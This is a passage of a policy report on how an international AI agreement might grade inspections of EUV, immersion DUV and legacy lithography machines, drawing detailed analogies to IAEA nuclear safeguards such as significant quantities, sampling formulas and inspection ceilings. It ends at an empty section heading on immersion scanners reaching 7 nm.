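# Graded inspection of EUV, immersion DUV and legacy lithography machines under an AI agreement

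## Which machines would be inspected, and under what kind of agreement?

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, a step in making every modern chip, including those that train and run large AI models. Only a handful of companies can build these machines. If states agreed to limit AI development, they would want to know that nobody was making AI chips in secret, and lithography machines would be an obvious thing to inspect. The newest machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and print the finest patterns, while the oldest still in service make simple parts for cars and household appliances. Graded inspection means checking some kinds of machine more often and more closely than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, already inspects nuclear sites this way.

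### Scanners, nodes and accelerators

A scanner is a lithography machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer one small patch, or field, at a time. Light picks up the pattern for one layer of the chip from a plate called a mask, and optics shrink the image and project it onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The wafer then moves so that the scanner can expose the next field. Afterwards, other machines etch material away or add more, and the wafer returns for its next layer. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the whole process takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines. A chip factory, or "fab", costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and the machines account for 70 to 80 percent of that.

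How fine a pattern a scanner can print depends mostly on its light. The usual rule is the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and its physical lower limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

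EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. For the standard models, which have an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 10 nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a laser produces the light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, and the Dutch government has barred exports to China since 2019.

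Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use 193 nm light and keep water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, which no lens in air can reach, and this gives a resolution floor of about 36 nm. Legacy tools are dry 193 nm machines, with a floor of roughly 50 nm, and machines that use 248 nm (KrF) or 365 nm (i-line) light, which print even coarser features.

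The 36 nm floor applies only to a single exposure. A fab can print lines closer together than the formula allows by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multi-patterning. This matters for inspection because it makes the limits of what an immersion scanner can make less clear.

Fabs describe their processes by node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The number once referred to a real dimension on the chip but now labels a generation of process. On a typical 7 nm process, the finest wiring repeats about every 40 nm, a half-pitch of 20 nm. An EUV scanner can print wiring this fine in one exposure, while an immersion scanner needs several. A mature-node fab is one whose declared production is at 28 nm or older.

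An AI accelerator is a package of logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. Different companies make the two in different fabs, and a packaging plant joins them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts only three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and notes that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging. Memory makers use scanners too, so an inspector accounting for accelerators would have to inspect memory fabs as well as logic fabs.

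### The agreement, and two ways to vary an inspection

No such agreement exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They conceded that the political will for it was missing. The idea has more support now, at least inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools, according to *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

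Under the agreement, states would declare their chip fabs, the machines in them and what they produce. Inspectors would check these declarations and look for undeclared production. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks. At declared sites, they take measurements, verify the layout and maintain surveillance. To find secret sites, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information, and then investigate suspicious sites, as Mauricio Baker describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

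Inspectors would look at lithography machines as well as data centers because small data centers are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can usually detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator) if nobody is hiding it. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive appearance from outside. If inspectors can account for accelerators as they leave the fab, they have less to search for later.

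An inspectorate can choose how often it checks separately from how deeply it looks. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of Soviet and American missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). They could weigh the larger vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but Scher and colleagues point out that the inspectors could not go inside the trucks or the plant. Their checking was therefore continuous but shallow. A team that spent two weeks a year inside a fab, reading the scanners' exposure logs, would check less often but in more depth.

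A graded scheme has to specify which machines are inspected and under what kind of agreement. It might have three inspection levels: intensive, intermediate and declaration-only. At the declaration-only level, the operator would report its machines and receive no routine visits. These levels are illustrative, and no published proposal sets them out.

### What the existing proposals cover

Inspecting fabs is a fairly common idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates it as highly feasible in under a year. Inspectors would use visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorized. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, which makes this easier. But the rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the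 September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart say their estimates are quick and that they have low confidence in most of them.

They are less hopeful about tracking the inputs to chipmaking, which they rate as medium in feasibility and one to three years away. But that rating covers everything from raw materials to clean-room components, and they doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Scanners alone should be easier to track, since each one is huge, expensive and known to its maker.

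When writers on verification single out a machine, it is nearly always the EUV scanner. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines and similar components could prevent covert chip production for years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose tracking EUV machines to identify every relevant fab, but refer readers elsewhere for the details. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists equipment restrictions, with EUV machines as the example, alongside fab inspections, monitoring for new fabs and verified shutdowns. The result is a crude grading that no one argues for, in which EUV machines get the attention and other lithography machines get little or none. Scher and Thiergart do note, however, that the value of tracking depends on whether other ways of producing chips become viable.

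The MIRI draft is the most detailed on production. Under its Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or potentially could, from the fabrication of logic and HBM through testing and packaging to assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would stop. Chip transfers between member states would have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of machines for making AI chips would need a consensus of the executive council, which at first means the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can produce for many, and they worry about a state that joins, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

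The draft also has a gap that affects immersion scanners. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to make AI chips, including lithography machines, and leaves the full list to an annex. Equipment for other advanced chips, meaning chips at 28 nm or better, can move freely between member states. Read literally, this lets an immersion scanner that prints phone chips move freely until somebody uses the same machine to make accelerators. An annex could fix this by listing machines by what they can do, but its drafters would then have to decide which immersion and legacy machines to include.

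Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals. They found fab inspections in three, including the proposals by Harack and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. They found export controls on fab equipment in two, the MIRI draft and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. None of the eight has both measures, but six include some tracking of chip production.

That makes the field look more divided than it is. The MIRI draft has no mark for fab inspections, but its Article VI puts chip production facilities under monitoring. Scher and Thiergart have no mark for equipment controls, but they call for multilateral export controls on chip production equipment so that fewer countries need monitoring. It is probably more informative that three of the eight proposals have neither mark. One of these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),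 concentrates on how thousands of chips are used over months. Its six layers of verification range from security features on the chip to whistleblowers and national intelligence.

### How far anyone grades

Some of these proposals do grade inspections, but by other criteria. Article VII of the MIRI draft provides for "differentiated" verification, in which the technical body would vary its methods according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. The article covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and leaves out fabs. Its two criteria can also conflict, because a site that is likely to do AI work deserves more scrutiny, but if it is also sensitive, it might get more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. A fab that makes chips for an army would raise the same difficulty.

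Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closer to grading inspections by frequency. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and propose a new inspectorate for AI. Its first layer would be a monitoring network that draws on power-grid data, cloud usage patterns and semiconductor export data. Inspectors would visit a site when something looked anomalous or a state asked, and would visit "top-tier facilities" routinely. They do not say what puts a facility in the top tier, and they do not discuss lithography.

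Two other recent papers cover related topics but don't address the question directly. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all nuclear material at a site. Krawec adapts it into an inventory of data center hardware, which could easily be extended to list scanners with their serial numbers and locations. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, study fabs, but they focus on whether anyone has tampered with the chips. A fab could pass that test on every declared chip and still make undeclared ones.

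None of these proposals appears to set the frequency or depth of inspection by type of lithography machine. Writers on export controls more often distinguish between types. The United States already requires a license for specific items such as EUV scanners, and AEI wants controls based on a tool's technical performance. But export rules apply when a machine or service crosses a border, so they don't specify how often to inspect a scanner that has been in a fab for ten years.

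### The case for grading, and the worry

The main argument for grading inspections is that inspectors are scarce. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect recruitment to be harder for AI, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers may earn $500,000 or more. Fab inspectors would need to know lithography rather than machine learning, and most lithography experts work for the companies that would be inspected.

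In discussing data centers, Harack and colleagues similarly point out that nobody could fully inspect the world's millions of AI chips quickly. They suggest a thorough check at the start, then repeat visits after hardware changes or on request, and random visits where only a local check will do. There are far fewer scanners than chips, so thorough inspection is more practical, especially for EUV, where the machines are fewest and the output per machine matters most. But closer inspection also makes inspectors more likely to see, even by accident, process secrets that a fab's competitors would want, which is a reason to inspect each machine no more closely than its importance warrants.

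A state that wants to cheat may use the machines that inspectors watch least. ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, so an agreement that reserved intensive inspection for those scanners would find nothing to inspect in one of the two countries it most needs to cover. Yet Chinese firms do make AI chips, using older machines and less efficient processes. IAPS puts their 2026 output at only 1 to 2 percent of what American companies produce, and reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to obtain immersion scanners. Fabs at 28 nm generally own immersion scanners too. A fab that honestly declares itself mature may therefore have part of what it needs to make more advanced chips through multi-patterning, and it would not need a secret building to do so.

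Whether an output of that size matters depends on how many accelerators it takes to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because fabs that can make them are too large and complex to build in secret. They also expect fab controls to weaken as the amount of computing that counts as dangerous falls, and say that tracking the equipment would then help. If the limit is tens of thousands of accelerators, inspectors can probably go long periods without inspecting the less advanced machines. But the MIRI draft sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about sixty logic dies of the H100's size, so even on an older process a few wafers could supply the logic for a cluster above that threshold.

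## How does the IAEA decide how often and how closely to inspect?

The IAEA starts from the amount of nuclear material that could yield one bomb, estimates how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts, and times its inspections accordingly. The state's agreement with the IAEA caps the number of days that inspectors may spend at each site.

### From a quantity to a schedule

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235 (U-235), which is about 0.7 percent in nature. A significant quantity of uranium contains 25 kg of U-235 at an enrichment of 20 percent or more, and 75 kg of U-235 below that. The figures allow for losses during processing,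 and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

The IAEA also sorts material by how much processing it still needs before it can be used in a weapon, because eight kilograms of plutonium metal is a more urgent problem than the same amount in spent reactor fuel. Direct-use material, mainly plutonium and highly enriched uranium, can go into a weapon without more enrichment or time in a reactor. Direct-use material in spent fuel counts as irradiated, and a state would first have to separate it from the radioactive fission products. Indirect-use material, such as natural uranium and the low-enriched fuel in most power reactors, needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

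Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would take to turn each kind of nuclear material into finished metal components for a nuclear weapon. It assumes the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimate leaves out transport and final assembly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
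|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide, other compounds or scrap | 1 month |
| Irradiated direct-use | Same as unirradiated | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Indirect-use | 75 kg of U-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

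The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary. The timeliness goals, which are the target times for detecting a diversion, come from the 2001 edition because the 2022 edition gives no numbers for them. The system has changed little in decades. The IAEA already used 8 kg for plutonium and timeliness goals of four weeks, three months and twelve months when it described its methods in *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1985).

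The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. A well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into components in 7 to 10 days, yet inspectors aim to detect the loss within a month. In 1985 the IAEA explained that it adapted the goals to conditions at each facility and that they also reflected its resources. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported a wide range of views on how to define timeliness and how much was necessary. They wrote that many member states had come to care less about deterring diversion through the risk of early detection than about assurance that nobody had diverted anything, which can wait for an annual report.

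The remaining number is the probability of catching a diversion. Inspectors rarely measure everything, so they check a random sample. The 2022 glossary gives the formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, and β is the accepted chance that inspectors will miss the diversion. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to get the quantity of concern. If a store holds 100 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four to get 8 kg. To have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty drum, inspectors must check 44. For a 50 percent chance they need 16, and for a 20 percent chance only 6. These three probabilities are the IAEA's standard high, medium and low levels, so the number of drums inspectors check can vary a great deal even if the inspection date stays the same.

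The formula assumes that the instrument always detects a tampered drum. A state might instead skim a little from every drum. Almost any sample would then include a tampered one, but a quick radiation check would probably miss the small shortfall. Inspectors therefore test some of the sampled drums with methods that can detect an empty drum, and others with more precise methods that can detect a small shortfall. They also have to limit false alarms, because each one has to be investigated. The 1985 booklet set the limit for the false-alarm rate, before any follow-up, at under 5 percent.

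Evidence of misuse, unlike drums, may be gone by the time an inspector arrives. The IAEA's example of misuse is a state that puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium, then removes it. Running undeclared wafers through a declared scanner would be similar. The chance of catching such misuse depends on how often inspectors visit and how long the evidence lasts. If it lasts a month, four visits a year on independently random dates would have about a 29 percent chance of coinciding with it, and twelve visits about 65 percent. Records that the operator cannot easily erase would make the evidence last longer, and might help more than extra visits.

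The IAEA has not always met its own goals. According to the FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the IAEA fully met its quantity goal in 2000 at 88 percent of the 276 evaluated facilities with direct-use material, and its timeliness goal at 85 percent. It met the quantity goal at 93 percent of the 58 facilities that held unirradiated direct-use material, the most dangerous kind.

### The legal ceiling

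For states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the safeguards agreement follows a model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 78 commits the IAEA to keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and paragraphs 79 and 80 set hard limits on those inspections.

Most of the limits depend on effective kilograms, a unit that weights material by its type and enrichment. Under paragraph 104, a kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts as the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 percent counts as 0.81 effective kilograms and one at 4 percent as 0.0016. A kilogram of natural uranium counts as 0.0001, and a kilogram of thorium as half that.

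| Facility | Most routine inspection allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactors and sealed stores | One sixth of a person-year (50 person-days) |
| Other facilities with plutonium or uranium above 5 percent enrichment | 30 × √E person-days, with a floor of 1.5 person-years (450 person-days) |
| All other facilities | One third of a person-year plus 0.4 × E person-days (100 + 0.4E) |

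E is the facility's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the facility for up to eight hours, and a person-year is 300 person-days.

Suppose a fuel plant has 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent. That is 10,000 × 0.04², or 16 effective kilograms, so the ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 16, or about 106 person-days a year. A second plant has 100 kg enriched to 90 percent, which is 100 × 0.9², or 81 effective kilograms. The square-root formula gives 30 × √81, or 270 person-days, but the ceiling for this kind of plant is never below 450. This minimum applies until a plant has 225 effective kilograms, or about 278 kg of uranium at 90 percent.

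The IAEA may spend four times as long at the plant with highly enriched uranium, even though it holds material for fewer bombs, because that material is weeks rather than months from being weapon parts. Its 100 kg of uranium contains 90 kg of U-235, or 3.6 significant quantities, while the 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the other plant contains 400 kg, or more than five. By the same reasoning, one EUV scanner could count for more than a hall full of older machines, but nobody appears to have proposed an "effective scanner" unit or said what the weights would be.

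The threshold of 5 effective kilograms has a similar effect. It corresponds to 5 kg of plutonium, which is less than a significant quantity, or 3,125 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which is about 1.7 significant quantities. A site can therefore have enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb and receive no more than one routine inspection a year, which is consistent with the one-year timeliness goal for such material.

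In practice, inspectors stay well below the ceilings. In 1982 the ceilings for everything under safeguards totalled about 43,000 person-days a year, and the IAEA had agreed with states on about a quarter of that. Paragraph 81 lists the factors that should determine the actual figure: the form of the material and how easy it is to reach, the quality of the state's own accounting system, the rest of its nuclear industry, its nuclear trade with other states, and advances in inspection technology. Under paragraph 82, a state that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities can ask for consultations. Person-days are a rough measure, since according to the 1985 booklet one could mean eight hours of inspection or a very short stop to change the film in a camera.

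The amount of advance notice also depends on the material. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice in most other cases. They may also make some routine inspections without notice.

An older type of agreement, which covers only specified items and facilities, limits the number of visits a year but not how long each one lasts. Reactors with less than 1 effective kilogram get no routine inspections, and those with between 1 and 5 get at most one a year. The maximum then rises from two a year to twelve at 60 effective kilograms, and above that inspectors have a right of access at all times. A cap on person-days would probably suit fabs better, because it lets the inspectorate choose between a few long visits and many short ones.

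### Counting fuel assemblies and measuring powder

Inspectors' work at a site depends largely on whether the nuclear material comes in separate items they can count. The IAEA calls a light-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, an item facility. Its uranium arrives inside fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods, and normally stays there until after it leaves the site. Inspectors can count the assemblies, read their serial numbers and compare the result with the operator's records. They also seal the reactor, which the operator opens only to refuel every 12 to 18 months, and leave cameras recording the pond where spent fuel cools. Anyone removing a spent assembly would need a large, heavy container, which would be visible in the recordings.

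The IAEA also plans for attempts to deceive inspectors. A state might replace spent assemblies with dummies, so inspectors look for Cerenkov light, the faint glow that real spent fuel gives off under water. It might borrow assemblies from another reactor for the day of the count, so inspectors visit both sites at once or rely on seals and cameras. In a typical year in the 1980s, inspectors made one full check of the inventory, which took 5 to 8 person-days, and several shorter visits, timed to meet the three-month goal for spent fuel. The year's inspections took 14 to 16 person-days in total, against a ceiling of 50.

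A plant that makes the fuel is harder to inspect. Uranium hexafluoride arrives as a solid in large cylinders. The plant converts it to uranium oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, bakes and grinds them, and loads them into rods. Until the pellets are inside rods, the material is loose, and someone could remove a little at almost any stage. The IAEA calls this a bulk facility, where counting isn't enough. At least once a year, the operator stops production for a few days, cleans out the process lines and labels everything. Inspectors then weigh containers, measure radiation from a random selection and send samples to a laboratory.

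The amount of nuclear material in a plant's records never quite matches the amount the operator finds. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", and it usually comes from innocent causes such as measurement error and residue in the pipes. But a state could also divert material and pass off the loss as measurement error. A plant that processes 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 3 percent enrichment handles 15 tonnes of U-235, or 200 significant quantities, so an error of half a percent would be enough to hide one of them. In 1985 the IAEA could set its accounting goal at one significant quantity or less for most fuel plants, but the goal was several significant quantities for a few large ones.

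Because of this measuring, inspectors spent 70 to 80 person-days a year at a medium-sized plant for low-enriched fuel, about five times as many as at a reactor, and 150 to 200 at a large one. The maximum for a plant with a throughput of 500 tonnes was 280, the figure the formula gives for 3 percent enrichment. Plants that handled plutonium or highly enriched uranium required up to 600. They had two to four full inventories a year instead of one or two, and inspectors also came once or twice a month in between. Inspection effort therefore depends separately on the type of facility and the type of material.

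Inspectors have since found ways to depend less on fixed visits. At fuel plants they can use short notice random inspections. The operator files its operating data in an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, before it knows when inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at random times and check whether the plant matches the latest entry. A state can no longer hide discrepancies before a scheduled visit, because the operator has already filed the data that inspectors will check. At some plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protect the design of the machines. Chip companies would want similar rules to protect their processes.

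A scanner is an item, since it has a serial number and nobody can remove a small amount of it. But counting scanners the way inspectors count fuel assemblies would only show that they were still in the building. To find out what the scanners had printed, inspectors would have to follow thousands of wafers through hundreds of steps, which is more like the problem at a fuel plant. Fabs also discard faulty chips, and a cheat could report good chips as scrap. Inspectors would therefore need to know how much scrap is normal, just as the IAEA needs to know how much measurement error is normal.

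### The lightest treatment

At the bottom of the scale, the IAEA leaves some material almost alone. INFCIRC/153 does not apply its inspection procedures to uranium in mines or ore-processing plants. A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (with uranium counting for less the lower its enrichment), 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of thorium. These limits apply to the whole state, not to each building. A state can also get exemptions for particular uses, such as gram quantities inside measuring instruments.

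Exempt material loses its exemption if a state wants to process or store it together with material under safeguards, because inspectors could not otherwise tell the two apart. Under a similar rule for scanners, an old machine would lose its exemption if its owner moved it into a building with immersion scanners.

A small quantities protocol does the same for a whole country. A state with very little nuclear material, and none in a nuclear facility, can add the protocol to its safeguards agreement to suspend most of the detailed procedures, including routine inspections. Around a hundred states have one. The original 1974 version gave the IAEA little means of checking that a state still qualified. A revision in the mid-2000s restored the state's duty to report what material it had and the IAEA's right to inspect. It also excluded states that had a nuclear facility or planned to build one.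 Even the lightest level of inspection therefore needs an initial declaration and some right to check it.

The IAEA treats neptunium and americium differently again. Both are radioactive elements that form in reactor fuel, and a state might be able to use them in a nuclear explosive. But the IAEA's statute does not define them as nuclear material, so the usual accounting rules don't apply. Since 1999 the IAEA has instead monitored them under a scheme with the states concerned. The main technique, described in the IAEA's glossary, is flow-sheet verification, which covers plants that have material containing either element and could separate it, even if they don't do so now. Inspectors check that the plant is running as its operator declared, without trying to account for every gram. The check would show whether someone had started to separate and accumulate the elements.

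A plant under flow-sheet verification is probably the closest nuclear parallel to a mature-node fab with immersion scanners. In both cases the declared products are harmless, and the concern is that the operator could change the process to make something else. Flow-sheet verification lets inspectors watch for that change without inspecting the plant as closely as they would if it had already happened. It goes beyond a declaration because inspectors need some access to the plant.

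### From uniform criteria to a plan for each state

Ceilings and goals left inspectors a lot of discretion, and for a time the IAEA tried to reduce it. When Jennekens became head of its safeguards department in 1987, he wanted inspections to be more consistent around the world. James Larrimore, technical secretary of the team that drew up the Safeguards Criteria, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the work took three years. The IAEA introduced the criteria in 1991. For each type of facility, they specified which checks to make, how often and how thoroughly, based on the type and quantity of material. They were based on the assumption that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else the IAEA knew about that state.

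Under uniform rules, no state can complain of being singled out. But when inspection effort depends on how much material a state declares, the countries with the largest civilian industries get the most inspections, even if they arouse little suspicion. According to Larrimore, NPT states with large nuclear programs felt they were inspected too much, and other critics called the criteria too prescriptive and inflexible. A worse problem emerged in 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program showed that thorough checks of declared material do little to find what a state has not declared.

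In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has one in force, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion, and may then inspect some declared facilities less. The 2001 glossary also allowed longer timeliness goals in such states, on the grounds that detecting diverted fuel is less urgent in a country that probably has no hidden plant to process it.

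In the early 2000s, the IAEA began writing a separate plan for each state, called a State-level approach. Each plan starts with an acquisition path analysis, which sets out the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. In one path from the IAEA's glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a secret site. The analysis does not cover whether the state wants to do any of this.

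For each path, the IAEA then sets technical objectives, such as detecting a particular step, and prioritizes the most important ones. It gives each objective a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. After setting these targets, it chooses the inspections, decides their frequency and intensity, and puts them into an annual plan.

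Planners also consider six factors about the state:

- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion that the IAEA has drawn
- the nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the competence of the national accounting system
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as random visits or remote data transmission
- how far the state cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience in the country

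As a result, the IAEA may treat the same type of facility differently in different countries. A pond of spent fuel is more worrying in a state that can already extract plutonium than in one that would first have to build a plant to do so. Similarly, a fab with immersion scanners is more worrying in a country that can also make or buy high-bandwidth memory.

Some states feared unequal treatment, so the IAEA (2014) assured its governing board that the new approach created no additional rights or obligations. It promised to use the same process for every state with the same type of agreement, and to keep the accounting of nuclear material, with checks on the ground, at the core of the system. Larrimore says the guiding principle was "differentiation without discrimination". The IAEA had been able to treat states somewhat differently from the start, because paragraph 81 lets it take account of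 a state's accounting system and the rest of its nuclear industry. By 1985 it could agree to inspect less in Japan and the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear authority, because it had special arrangements to cooperate with their inspectors.

The IAEA still relies mainly on the older Safeguards Criteria for States where it has no State-level approach. An AI inspectorate might well have to begin with uniform rules too, because four of the six factors depend on agreements, cooperation and experience that it would not yet have.

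### Are the significant quantities too high?

Nearly every number in this system depends on the significant quantity, which some critics think the IAEA has set much too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* draws on earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. That work called the values for direct-use material technically indefensible and proposed cutting them to about an eighth. A significant quantity would then be about 1 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing about 3 kg of U-235.

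NPEC also points to an inconsistency between the IAEA's values for uranium. At 20 percent enrichment, 375 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of U-235, which is one significant quantity on the indirect-use scale. Enriching it to 93.5 percent would yield about 80 kg, or three significant quantities on the direct-use scale, so a state that diverted what the IAEA counts as one bomb's worth could end up with enough for three. The IAEA gives itself more time to detect the loss of the less enriched uranium, but that doesn't explain why the quantity should differ.

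In 1985 the IAEA said that physical and technical facts alone could not determine the values, and that it had chosen reasonable ones through "technico-political judgement and consensus". It also argued that inspections designed to detect a larger diversion still have some chance of detecting a smaller one. In the store of 100 drums, for example, a sample of 44 has a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of four drums and a 44 percent chance of detecting the loss of one.

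If the significant quantity of plutonium were 1 kg, as the critics propose, a state in the same example could get it from a single drum, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 drums to keep a 90 percent chance of detection. Any site with between 1 and 8 kg of plutonium would also go from having less than one significant quantity to more than one. The IAEA would need far more inspectors or would have to accept a lower chance of detection.

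These are good reasons for choosing a manageable planning figure, but they do not show that a state needs 8 kg to make a bomb. If a skilled designer could use much less, the figure does not fit the IAEA's own definition, the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. The plausible figures for an AI agreement span a much wider range, roughly a thousandfold, from the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft to tens of thousands of accelerators. Negotiators would also have no physical threshold like critical mass on which to base their choice.

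## Which lithography machines can make AI accelerators, and how many?

EUV and immersion scanners can both print the logic dies of an AI accelerator, and legacy tools print many of the remaining layers. In theory, one immersion scanner could print the logic for 10,000 accelerators of H100 performance in about three weeks, and an EUV scanner could print its share of the layers for the same number in less than a day. Real output is far lower, because accelerators also need memory, packaging and many other machines. But shortages of these would hinder a secret program to make 10,000 accelerators much less than they would hinder the production of millions.

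### What each machine contributes

A leading fab sends the same wafer through several kinds of lithography machine. EUV machines print the most intricate layers, usually in one exposure each, while DUV machines print most of the layers, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. Fabs use dry machines for simpler layers because those machines cost less to run. An accelerator from TSMC therefore depends on immersion and legacy machines as well as EUV.

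ASML sells two kinds of EUV scanner. The latest standard model, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, handles 220 wafers an hour. A newer kind, with an aperture of 0.55, prints finer features at 175 wafers an hour, and ASML expects it to start supporting mass production in 2027. When presenting its 2025 results, ASML told journalists that chipmakers are also using EUV for more of the layers in each chip (AllMind AI's transcript, *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*).

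Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also requires lithography scanners. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, and makers of advanced DRAM bought more EUV machines in 2025 as the cost per exposure fell. Chinese memory makers have to work without EUV. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Congress that every chip from companies like Huawei, and every unit of the HBM that AI needs, is made with ASML's immersion machines (Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*). That is plausible for the chips and memory China makes itself, but Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025 had logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI.

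Lithography machines that use 365 nm light, the oldest wavelength, also help make accelerators. The logic dies and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no circuits of its own. In 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, a 365 nm machine. Packaging plants could also do the work with their existing equipment, but the new scanner is up to four times as productive.

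Legacy tools are therefore necessary for accelerators, but so many other products need them that an inspector learns very little from finding one in a fab. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still running. They make parts for cars, consumer electronics and data centers, and around two-thirds of the components in a device such as a new smartphone.

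### How immersion scanners reach 7 nm

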